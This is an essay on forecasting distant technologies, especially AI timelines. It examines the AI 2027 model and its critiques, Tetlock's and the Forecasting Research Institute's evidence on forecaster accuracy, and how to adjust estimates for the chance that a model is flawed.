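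He defends the exercise by arguing that basic theory can predict important features of a distant future, and that few people try because they get little reward for it. From 1984 to 1993 he worked on Xanadu, an early hypertext project whose members, he writes, foresaw many key aspects of the World Wide Web. He also cites John Watkins, an engineer who described the year 2000 in a 1900 article.

Alexander thought this overstated the case. By his count, only eight of Watkins's 28 predictions were even somewhat correct. Watkins had expected English to drop the letters C, X and Q. Alexander saw a similar mistake in Hanson's assumption that competition will lead future societies to adopt the most efficient institutions.

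Alexander also doubted the main condition, that ems will arrive before human-level AI. Hanson had asked experienced AI researchers how far their own fields had come in 20 years. They typically said 5 to 10 percent of the way to human-level ability, which at a constant pace implies 200 to 400 years in total. He had used the same method to estimate when nanotechnology would arrive. Alexander complained that Hanson had set aside published surveys of AI researchers, which gave less than 50 years, and had apparently not asked any neuroscientists about ems. He noted that researchers were still struggling to simulate a nematode worm, which has only a few hundred neurons. AI has since advanced far more than brain emulation, so Hanson's condition looks much less likely than it did in 2016.

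If AI comes first, Hanson's account of an em society will never be tested, so events won't have refuted it. A conditional forecast is useful for planning only if its condition is reasonably likely, and people can score it only if the condition comes true. Until then, they can check its separate steps, as Epoch AI's analysis does for wages.

### Biological anchors

In her 2020 "biological anchors" model, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing it would take to train a system like the human brain, allowed for improvements in algorithms, and projected when that much computing would be available. Her median date for AI with an impact as large as the industrial revolution's is usually quoted as 2052, although the write-up of the *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Kokotajlo, reports it as 2050.

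Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that the amount one needs is a poor guide to the amount the other needs. Cotra moved her median forecast to about 2040 in 2022, after two years of rapid progress. Davidson later built a model that kept her method of estimating the computing required but also accounted for AI's help with AI research. The model first gave a date of 2040, but with newer data on computing and algorithms it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s.

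The explicit inputs made these revisions possible, but better data on computing could not resolve Yudkowsky's objection, which was about whether the brain is the right comparison. The AI Futures Project now prefers to extrapolate from AI systems' performance on tasks, which it considers better evidence than a comparison with the brain.

### How AI 2027 turned task lengths into a date

The group's best-known work is AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario published in April 2025. Alexander, who had found Hanson's book implausibly detailed, wrote the story. In it, AI takes over coding in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, said in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. Vague claims are more likely to be true, but he thought working through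 specific ones was still valuable. The authors considered 2027 one of the most likely years for these events, but most of them had later median forecasts.

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, set out the model behind the date. It predicts when a company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task its best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. The main data come from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems on software tasks and records how long skilled people take to do them. METR estimates each system's chance of success as

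chance of success = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = eˣ ÷ (1 + eˣ)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the system's time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the system has a 50 percent chance of success. Lifland and Jurkovic used a stricter time horizon, the task length at which a system succeeds 80 percent of the time. For the best public system in early 2025, that was 15 minutes.

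They then had to judge what horizon a superhuman coder would need. Nikola Jurkovic chose 1.5 months of working time, or 250 hours, and Lifland chose ten years, or 20,000 hours. Both thought the horizon was doubling about every 4.5 months, and both gave a 40 to 45 percent chance that each doubling would take 10 percent less time than the last.

| | Jurkovic's threshold | Lifland's threshold |
|---|---|---|
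| Doublings needed from 15 minutes | 10 | 16 |
| Time needed if every doubling takes 4.5 months | 45 months | 73 months |
| Time needed if each doubling is 10% shorter | 29 months | 37 months |

Lifland and Jurkovic added about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one because companies have better systems than they release. They also assumed that AI would increasingly speed up AI research. With Lifland's central values, the full model gives September 2028 for steady doublings and January 2027 for accelerating ones. Without that speedup, the same inputs would give roughly 2031 and 2028. The forecast therefore depends heavily on assumptions about whether doublings accelerate and how much AI speeds up research, as well as on METR's measurements.

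Lifland preferred a second version of the model. It starts with the date when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and then adds time for each remaining gap, such as handling large programs or working without feedback. His median was 2028 and Jurkovic's was 2027. Professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch used the same list of gaps and got 2032, mainly because they thought the gaps were larger. They allowed 18 months for working without feedback, while Lifland allowed six and Jurkovic three.

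### titotal's critique

A computational physicist who writes under the name titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, went through the equations and the code. The accelerating curve has an odd property. If each doubling is 10 percent shorter than the last, the time needed for *n* doublings is

4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1 months

As *n* grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total cannot exceed 45 months. The horizon becomes infinite within that time, whatever its starting value. One reader changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the simulation still gave a median of 2035, with a peak in 2026. In the central calculation with Lifland's threshold, this change adds 36 doublings but only eight months.

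Lifland answered that someone who started from a much shorter horizon should also think acceleration less likely. He expected acceleration mainly at long horizons, because going from 100-year to 1,000-year tasks seemed easier to him than going from one-day to ten-day tasks. titotal suspected the opposite, since AI systems learn from examples and there are far more examples of short tasks. Lifland's answer makes the nanosecond test less damaging, but it also means the acceleration comes from his judgement about tasks far longer than any METR had measured.

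METR's 11 data points could not show which growth curve was right. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to them, and both matched about equally well, but one reached infinity by 2030 while the other gave a horizon of only a few months by then. In a wider comparison of six curves, each with a plausible rationale, the date for a superhuman coder ranged from 2026 to never. METR's own extrapolation assumed steady exponential growth, and *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) points out that fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon builds that assumption into the method.

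titotal also ran the model backwards from 2025. It implied that AI research was going about 66 percent faster than in 2022, although Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools had sped up progress on algorithms by only 3 to 30 percent. In December 2025 the authors disclosed a bug in this part of the code. In their example, AI's help rises from 1.1 times the normal pace of research to 8.5 times, and should be 1.87 times at the halfway point, but the code made it 3.06. This brought the median forward by about nine months. The formula they had intended never falls below 1 when run backwards, so titotal's check had found a symptom of the bug six months earlier.

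The model did not produce the best-known graph from AI 2027. The graph showed horizons curving steeply upwards. According to its caption, each doubling was 15 percent easier, but the model used 10 percent. The graph also left out the two earliest systems, GPT-2 and GPT-3, and placed the newest one at 30 minutes instead of 15. Alexander and Kokotajlo had shared versions of it and compared new results with the curve. The second version of the model had a similar problem. Its write-up showed a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, but the forecasters had entered the date by hand. Lifland said the fit had informed their judgement.

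The authors paid titotal a $500 bounty and agreed that the graph was unrepresentative. They also dropped one argument for acceleration, that companies had begun to release their systems sooner after training them. titotal had shown that this would make progress look faster than it was. But they defended using judgement, saying the data were too sparse to forecast from alone, and still thought their model was the least bad available. Lifland said that even without any built-in acceleration, the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 was above 10 percent.

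*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* calls titotal's work valuable but argues that it sometimes demands too close a match with past data. This is a reasonable complaint, because a forecaster may have good reason to expect a trend to change. One commenter saw the AI 2027 model as a check that its authors' beliefs did not contradict known trends, rather than as the source of those beliefs. Another replied that with so many adjustable parameters, someone could find a trend to fit almost any belief. The second commenter is right that passing such a check is weak evidence. titotal's tests were more informative because the model could have passed them but failed.

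### What the authors rebuilt

Lifland had already revised the model in May 2025 and reported how much each change moved his median. Allowing for diminishing returns to research added 13 months to the median in the simpler version and eight in the other. titotal had criticised the model for treating the 10 percent shortening as certain, but letting it vary added only one month to each median. Such sensitivity checks show which disputes most affect the forecast.

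The AI Futures Project published a new model in December 2025. With Lifland's central values, it moved the forecast arrival of the superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031.

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI before it fully automates coding | 2 years |
| Slower growth in computing and staff | 1 year |
| Counting the computing that experiments need | 1 year |
| Revised estimates, mostly of how fast horizons grow | 1 year |

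Only about 0.6 years of this delay came from measured horizons growing more slowly than expected. Most of it came from corrections to the model of the process. Anyone who took the original range of dates as the full uncertainty would have missed the largest source of error.

The new model is still sensitive to the shape of the curve. With Kokotajlo's values, it predicts that AI will fully automate coding in 2029 if doublings get easier. With steady doublings, the date is 2034, or 2030 if the recent pace of one doubling every four months continues. Kokotajlo thinks people should use a model this detailed only after asking simpler questions, such as whether serious experts think the technology is possible. He dislikes calling the model "inside-viewy", consistent with his earlier advice to name the method instead.

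In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two ways of predicting when AI will automate coding. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue. The other uses "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, expected the amount above 1 to double every five months, and thought full automation would correspond to an uplift of 20. Growing from 1 to 19 above the baseline takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date in spring 2028. Starting from an uplift of 1.04, which he considered roughly the lowest plausible value, gives spring 2030.

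All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the methods share the same model of how computing and research will grow, and the same people chose the parameters. They said that they had tried not to look at the results while choosing, but that they might have been biased without realising it. Lifland had looked at the results of a simplified version before setting his uplift values.

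### Grading the scenario

AI 2027 gave dates for many of its predictions, so its authors could check it long before 2027. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found in February 2026 that measurable progress was going at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo revised this to about 75 percent in July.

| Prediction for 2025 | Predicted | Actual |
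|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| OpenAI valued at $500 billion | June | October |

Dividing the predicted interval by the pace score gives a new date. In the scenario, AI automates coding at the start of 2027, 1.75 years after April 2025. At 75 percent of the scenario's pace, this would take 2.3 years, until mid-2027. At 65 percent, it would take 2.7 years, until late 2027. These dates assume a constant pace, but Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing and staff to slow, so in February they moved the date to mid-2028.

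The score also depends on how the graders calculate it. In February, averaging over categories of prediction gave 58 to 66 percent, while averaging over individual predictions gave 75 percent. The August update put the pace between 70 and 90 percent, but it dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the large miss on SWE-bench Verified, so some of the improvement since February may come from that change. The titotal dispute also affects the grades, because time horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the original model but only 0.66 times the pace shown in the mistaken graph.

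Most of the scenario's qualitative predictions for 2025 did well, including that AI agents would impress people in demonstrations but be unreliable in practice. A later prediction was that China's government would bring the country's AI projects together in mid-2026, but the scenario's authors found no sign of this. No one could have derived that prediction from trends in computing or test scores, because it was about a political decision.

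A pace score can show that a scenario is running late, and roughly by how much. It is poor evidence for the scenario's central causal claim, that AI will speed up AI research enough to produce superintelligence within about a year of automating coding. In the scenario, most of that speedup comes after the start of 2027, and until then a model without this feedback could predict much the same test scores and revenue. Progress on coding uplift, which is more closely tied to the claim, was well behind schedule, but largely because the authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. Uplift is also hard to measure. An internal survey at the AI company Anthropic in April 2026 gave an average of 4, while METR found 1.04 to 1.2 in a study and warned that these figures were probably too low.

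In its August update, the AI Futures Project also clarified that its forecasts now assume AI will advance as fast as is technically feasible. This removes an ambiguity but makes the forecasts harder to refute, because if governments slow AI down and the predicted dates pass, the forecasters can say that their assumption did not hold.

Two models that assume different causes can still be tested against each other if they make different predictions about something observable. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that AI will not set off rapid self-improvement through software alone. In that model, time horizons grow in proportion to computing, so if computing grew half as fast, they would double every 14 months instead of every seven. In AI 2027's model, increasing help from AI could offset some of that slowdown. If growth in computing slows sharply and time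 horizons keep lengthening at nearly the old rate, that would be better evidence for AI 2027's account than any number of revenue figures that match its timeline.

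## Which kind of forecast has been more accurate?

Comparing forecasting methods requires many forecasts by many people, all scored by the same rule, because grading one scenario shows only how that scenario has done. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected such forecasts from 1987 to 2003. He asked various kinds of experts to put probabilities on future events, mostly political ones, and later checked what had happened.

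Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, reports that many of the experts did worse than chance, that none did as well as a simple rule that continued the existing trend in each case, and that a statistical model did best.

Tetlock sorted the experts by how they thought. "Hedgehogs" know one big thing, apply it everywhere and are confident in the results. "Foxes" know many small things, distrust grand theories and combine whatever seems relevant. The foxes were more accurate. This doesn't quite show that the outside view is more accurate, because foxes can reason about causes if they consider several, and hedgehogs can rely on a single statistical pattern. For example, someone who forecasts AI entirely from past jumps in growth is a hedgehog, as is someone who forecasts it entirely from a theory of self-improvement.

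Long familiarity with a subject may even make people slower to notice change. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock (2015) repeated a remark by John McLaughlin, a former deputy director of the CIA, that the analysts who first noticed East Germany falling apart were new to the subject, while the veterans were slowest. Tetlock compared this to an experiment in which people watched a blurred picture become clear. Those who watched from the beginning took longer to recognise it than those who joined halfway, because they had already settled on wrong guesses.

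### The Good Judgment Project

From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, ran a forecasting tournament with hundreds of questions, mostly about geopolitics, such as whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill anyone in 2013. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. They recruited thousands of volunteers and each year named the most accurate 2 percent superforecasters. About 70 percent of superforecasters kept that status the following year, so their success was not mainly luck.

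The tournament used the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is

score = 2 × (probability given − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible one scores 2, and a forecaster who always says 50 percent scores 0.5. The best superforecaster in the second year averaged 0.14. Someone who was always 93 percent confident, and right 93 percent of the time, would do about as well.

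The project also gave some volunteers, chosen at random, an hour of training on base rates, averaging, statistical models and common biases, which improved their scores by 6 to 11 percent. When trained forecasters noted which lessons they had used, only the use of comparison classes was associated with significantly better accuracy. This is some of the best evidence for using base rates outside construction and homework, but Kokotajlo points out that questions with an obvious comparison class may be easier. The randomised part of the study tested the whole hour of training, so it can't isolate the effect of the lesson on base rates.

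The superforecasters used both the outside view and the inside view. They typically split a question into parts, looked for base rates, adjusted cautiously for the details of the case, and then combined the result with other people's opinions. Tetlock also found hedgehogs useful, because their detailed theories give foxes ideas and questions they would not have thought of. So the superforecasters' record supports taking the outside view first, but it doesn't show that the inside view adds nothing.

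Nearly all the tournament's questions concerned events less than a year away, and none concerned anything much later than 400 days ahead. According to Tetlock, superforecasters predicting events 400 days away were about as accurate as ordinary volunteers predicting events 80 days away. In his earlier studies, hardly anyone did much better than chance on the questions about events five years away, and those who did were no more accurate than a simple extrapolation.

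### Forecasts for the year 2000

Few people have scored forecasts made several decades ahead, but Richard Albright did so in 2002. He used *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book in which the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright asked eight experts to rate how each prediction had turned out, and the panel judged about 45 percent of them accurate, according to *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser 2016).

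Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the predictions. They may not have meant this as a forecast of how many would come true, but Muehlhauser points to a second list in the book, of 25 "less likely" innovations. Kahn and Wiener would have accepted bets on these at odds between one to five and five to one, or probabilities between 17 and 83 percent. If they thought the first 100 were more likely than these, they must have given each a chance above 83 percent, so they were far too confident.

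The panel's highest-rated forecasts included business computers, satellite broadcasts to homes and cheap worldwide communication. Its lowest-rated were human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. Hibernation needed a scientific breakthrough that never came, so a forecaster could have got it wrong by misjudging the science. The explosives already existed in 1967, but hardly anyone chose to mine with them, so a forecaster could have got that one wrong by misjudging what people would want.

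This record is better evidence about how confident forecasters should be than about which method they should use. Nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely the same innovations were, so 45 percent may be a good result or a poor one. Many of the predictions were also vague, and the judges disagreed widely about how many had come true. Still, the result gives a forecaster who feels 90 percent sure about a technology 33 years away a reason to be less confident.

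### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which works with Tetlock, ran a tournament with longer horizons. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the other half were experts on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. From June to October they answered 172 questions, and the organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. Some questions were about outcomes as late as 2100, but 38 had answers by mid-2025.

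Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by a larger margin. The table shows the probability each group gave to results that AI systems later achieved.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
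| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

A single surprise of this kind proves little, because events that a well-calibrated forecaster considers 2.3 percent likely should still happen about once in 43 times. The experts gave the four outcomes 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. If the four questions were independent, multiplying these ratios would give odds of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But all four depended on how fast language models improved, and someone who misjudged that would have missed all of them, so the weight of the evidence is much closer to that of a single question.

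Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the opposite of their mistake about AI. Hydrogen from renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so they were more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Adjusting the climate forecasts toward faster progress because forecasters had been too cautious about AI would have made them worse.

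Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But the typical participant did not beat either of two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that did not occur, or about quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual's and perhaps slightly more accurate than predicting no change, but no more accurate than continuing the trend.

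The organisers had also hoped to learn whose views on distant risks to trust, but they found no meaningful correlation between people's accuracy on the 38 questions and how dangerous they thought the rest of the century would be. More questions can be scored in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance, and experts gave it 9 percent.

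### Forecasts of AI in 2025 and 2026

In mid-2025 the same institute began its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly asks more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters about AI and its effects. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who belongs to the panel, compared forecasts with outcomes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all underestimated progress, but AI experts had done so the least.

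| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | Todd: 23%, well above most panellists | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

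Even the panel's more optimistic forecasters underestimated AI progress in programming. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the top quarter of superforecasters expected AI systems to score at least 60 percent on the benchmark's hard problems by 2030, but systems had almost reached that score by the end of 2025.

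People who follow AI closely have sometimes done better over a single year. In a survey described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the actual figure was 40.7 percent. The median forecast was 12.6 percentage points too low on a test of simple computer use and 20 points too low on a test of hacking. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that people in the same survey underestimated AI companies' revenue growth but overestimated how much the public would care about AI.

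The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences answered a survey on future progress. According to Todd, their median date was about 2054 for AI to solve an unsolved problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes in 2000. That was later than the median a year earlier in the same series of surveys, which was 27 years, or about 2050, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*.

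AI solved one of these problems 21 months after the later survey. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, on 8 September 2026. By October, AI had also solved hundreds of other open problems.

A median date does not show how surprised a forecaster should be, since someone whose median is 2054 may still have given 2026 a small chance. Forecasts stated as probabilities are easier to judge. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median LEAP expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. Todd had given 7 percent by the end of 2027. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that even in the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters put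 the chance of a solution that year at only 5 percent. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to expect it. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's prediction "pure fantasy" when he made it in July 2025.

The wording of the LEAP question complicates the scoring. A problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute recognises the solution, which requires general acceptance by mathematicians and at least two years since publication. A solution from September 2026 therefore can't count before September 2028. Under these rules, Todd's 7 percent forecast for 2027 will earn a good score, although he considers the forecast a serious mistake.

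Forecasters did much better on the wider economy. Most expected AI to have had no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd finds that it has had none. In early 2025 he wrote that most of the economy would "continue pretty much as normal for a while." These forecasts deserve some credit, because someone who foresaw the progress in mathematics might easily have expected mass unemployment too. But someone who knew nothing about AI and predicted no change would also have been right. Predicting when the effects will become large will be a harder test.

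### Base rates, trends and inside knowledge

These studies compared experts with superforecasters, not people who took the inside view with people who took the outside view, and both groups use both views. Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* shows how one superforecaster, Dan Mayland, does this.

When LEAP asked what share of US ride-hailing trips self-driving cars would provide, Mayland started from the figure for late 2024, 0.27 percent. He read about the history of Waymo, the leading company, and compared how other technologies had spread. Then he imagined that his forecast had failed and asked why. A lenient government or a sudden success by Tesla could have made it too low, and a bad accident could have made it too high. After all this he settled on a doubling every year, which gives

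0.27% × 2³ = 2.2% for 2027, and 0.27% × 2⁶ = 17.3% for 2030

The median expert expected 7.3 percent for 2027. Mayland thought the experts gave too little weight to regulation and to the work of expanding from city to city. He based his number on a trend, but he needed causal reasoning to decide that the trend would neither speed up nor stall.

He considered a base rate for the Millennium problems. The seven problems are about 100 years old on average, and mathematicians had solved one of them, which is one success in roughly 700 problem-years. With six problems left, the chance of solving one is about 6/700 a year, or 4 percent over five years. His interviewer suggested counting from 2000 instead, when the Clay Mathematics Institute announced the prizes. One success in 25 years gives a chance of about 18 percent over five years. The older starting date biases the estimate downwards, because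 the institute chose only problems that nobody had yet solved. Both estimates are based on how fast human mathematicians work, but the question was about AI.

Mayland gave a 40 percent chance by 2030 and 80 percent by 2040. The biggest influence on him was a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had suggested in early 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Mayland had to judge whether Hassabis meant it. Other panellists may have missed or discounted the remark. The median forecast for 2030 was about 20 percent among both experts and superforecasters. Hassabis was nearly right about the date, though a rival company was the first to solve one.

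In this case, knowledge of the cause was a better guide than the historical record. Mathematicians' past rate of success told forecasters little once machines were doing the work, as Yudkowsky's argument about changed causes would suggest. Todd finds a similar pattern in company leaders' statements over the previous 18 months. The statements were slightly too optimistic, and a person who assumed that anything promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have done well. It would be risky to make this a general rule. Company leaders know about unreleased systems, but they also have products to sell, and they have not been right about every technology. Drexler's supporters knew more about molecular machines than most of their critics did, but the dates they predicted were far too early.

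Trend extrapolation has the best record of any single method here. It was more accurate than the experts in Tetlock's early studies, and neither the typical participant nor the combined forecast beat it in the 2022 tournament. It can count as either an inside or an outside view, and a forecaster still has to decide which trend to extend and how far back it should start.

LEAP's forecasts of time horizons show how much that choice matters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, when the longest time horizon at 80 percent success was 1.5 hours. The panel predicted what it would be at the end of the year, about 8.4 months later.

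| Assumption | Time horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months, the older trend | 1.5 × 2^(8.4/7) = 3.4 hours |
| Doubling every 4 months, the recent trend | 1.5 × 2^(8.4/4) = 6.4 hours |

The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5. Both numbers fit a continuation of the older trend, though the forecasters may have reached them another way. Todd predicted 6 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR announced that a new model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. Todd attributes many of his earlier errors to the same choice of which trend to continue. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he was unsure whether the faster pace would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the two trends.

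His other mistake was to expect benchmark scores to rise by the same number of points each year. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a score that doubles from 2 to 4 percent in one year will also double from 10 to 20 percent in a year, but someone who expects another two-point gain will predict 12. This mistake may explain some of the forecasts that were too low, and a forecaster can correct it without any theory of how AI works.

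The case for following trends is weaker outside technical progress. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Kokotajlo correctly predicted that text predictors would become chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves, and then agents, but most of the scenario's predictions about politics and culture failed. Nardo credits the successes to taking straight lines on logarithmic graphs seriously, even when they implied something that sounded like science fiction. There are few such lines in politics, and Nardo expects politics to matter more from now on.

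All of this evidence covers short periods. The 2022 tournament's questions were resolved within three years, and those resolved so far in LEAP took no more than about one year. It is unclear how much accuracy falls over such periods. Open Philanthropy examined an older set of AI forecasts on the website Metaculus and found that they narrowly beat chance. It found no strong evidence that forecasts were less accurate on two-year questions than on those under a year. Tetlock's five-year questions and Kahn and Wiener's list suggest that accuracy eventually falls substantially, but they involve different subjects and forecasters.

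The recent AI results come from one field during an unusually fast period. They are good evidence that forecasters should have followed the steeper trend in AI since 2024, but weak evidence about molecular nanotechnology or brain emulation, where nobody has a comparable trend to follow. The climate results are a reason not to assume that every technology will arrive earlier than people expect.

Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, LEAP's superforecasters raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040 about twice as much as the experts did. Their median date for AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 percent success was 2028, two years earlier than the experts'. Among forecasters who supposed that AGI would come before 2100, the median dates were still around mid-century, 2047 for superforecasters and 2050 for experts. Frequent revision helps forecasters on questions that are settled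 soon, but nobody knows yet whether these revisions have been large enough for a question about 2050.

### AI systems as forecasters

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI systems had probably matched skilled humans on ForecastBench, its test of forecasting ability (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). A year earlier, de Neufville, who works with a company that makes AI forecasting systems, had written that such systems could not compete with the best human forecasters.

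Results from Metaculus support the same conclusion. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of the ten best AI systems scored 20 points per question below a team of ten professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found that the gap had shrunk to 0.26 points by summer 2026, which is far too small to show that the professionals were better. Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every AI system.

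It is unknown whether this parity extends to long-range questions. Before the July result, Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objected that the questions with known answers were mostly short-range and data-rich, which suits AI. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the comparison, but its objection still applies to any question whose answer is decades away. AI forecasters have also shared human forecasters' main weakness. Alexander writes that both have underestimated AI progress every year.

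Forecasts about distant technologies often depend on a condition, such as Hanson's assumption that people will learn to copy brains. Around November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. When Alexander wrote in November 2026, the experts he had spoken to thought these systems were improving but still behind the best superforecasters. Causal questions are harder to score, because nobody can rerun history with one thing changed. The institute is therefore testing AI forecasters on *Freeciv*, a computer game about the growth of civilisations, in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

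## How much should the chance that a model is wrong change its answer?

Nobody can score a forecast for 2050 yet, so a forecaster who takes one from a model has to judge how likely the model is to be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how to include that judgement in the answer. When a report calculates the probability of an event, its figure holds only if its argument is sound. The full probability is

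P(event) = P(event if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(event if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Its argument looks solid, with only a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw, and if there is a flaw, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The total is then

0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

This is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so if the catastrophe happened, the odds would be about 1,000 to 1 that the report had been flawed.

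Doubt about a model can also lower an estimate. Suppose a model gives a technology a 90 percent chance of arriving within 20 years, but there is a 40 percent chance that the model is flawed. If the model is flawed, the forecaster uses a base rate of 5 percent, the share of comparable technologies that arrived that quickly. The combined estimate is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4, or 56 percent.

The same formula can be written as

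P(event) = fallback + P(sound) × (model's answer − fallback)

where the fallback is the probability of the event if the model is flawed. It has the same form as Kahneman and Tversky's correction for intuitive forecasts, with trust in the model in place of the correlation *r*. Doubt always moves the answer towards the fallback. Someone might object that a flawed model is as likely to be too low as too high, so doubt should make no difference on average. But when a model's answer is close to zero, almost any fallback is higher, and when the answer is close to 100 percent, almost any fallback is lower. Davidson used a fallback of zero when he allowed a 10 percent chance that AGI is impossible, which cut his other estimates by a tenth.

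### How often are arguments flawed?

To estimate the rate of serious flaws, Ord and colleagues started with retractions. Cokol and colleagues had found that journals in the medical database MEDLINE retracted about 6 papers per 100,000. They estimated that the rate would be between 1 and 10 per 1,000 if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The rate of serious flaws should be higher, because journals don't retract papers whose mistakes go unnoticed.

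A forecaster can also consider three sources of error separately:

P(sound) = P(theory is adequate) × P(model is adequate if the theory is) × P(calculations are correct)

Lord Kelvin estimated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old, but his theory was inadequate because nobody yet knew about radioactivity. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 had an adequate theory but a poor model, which left out a contribution from lithium-7. The explosion was 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they had predicted. A simple slip can also cause a failure, as when NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

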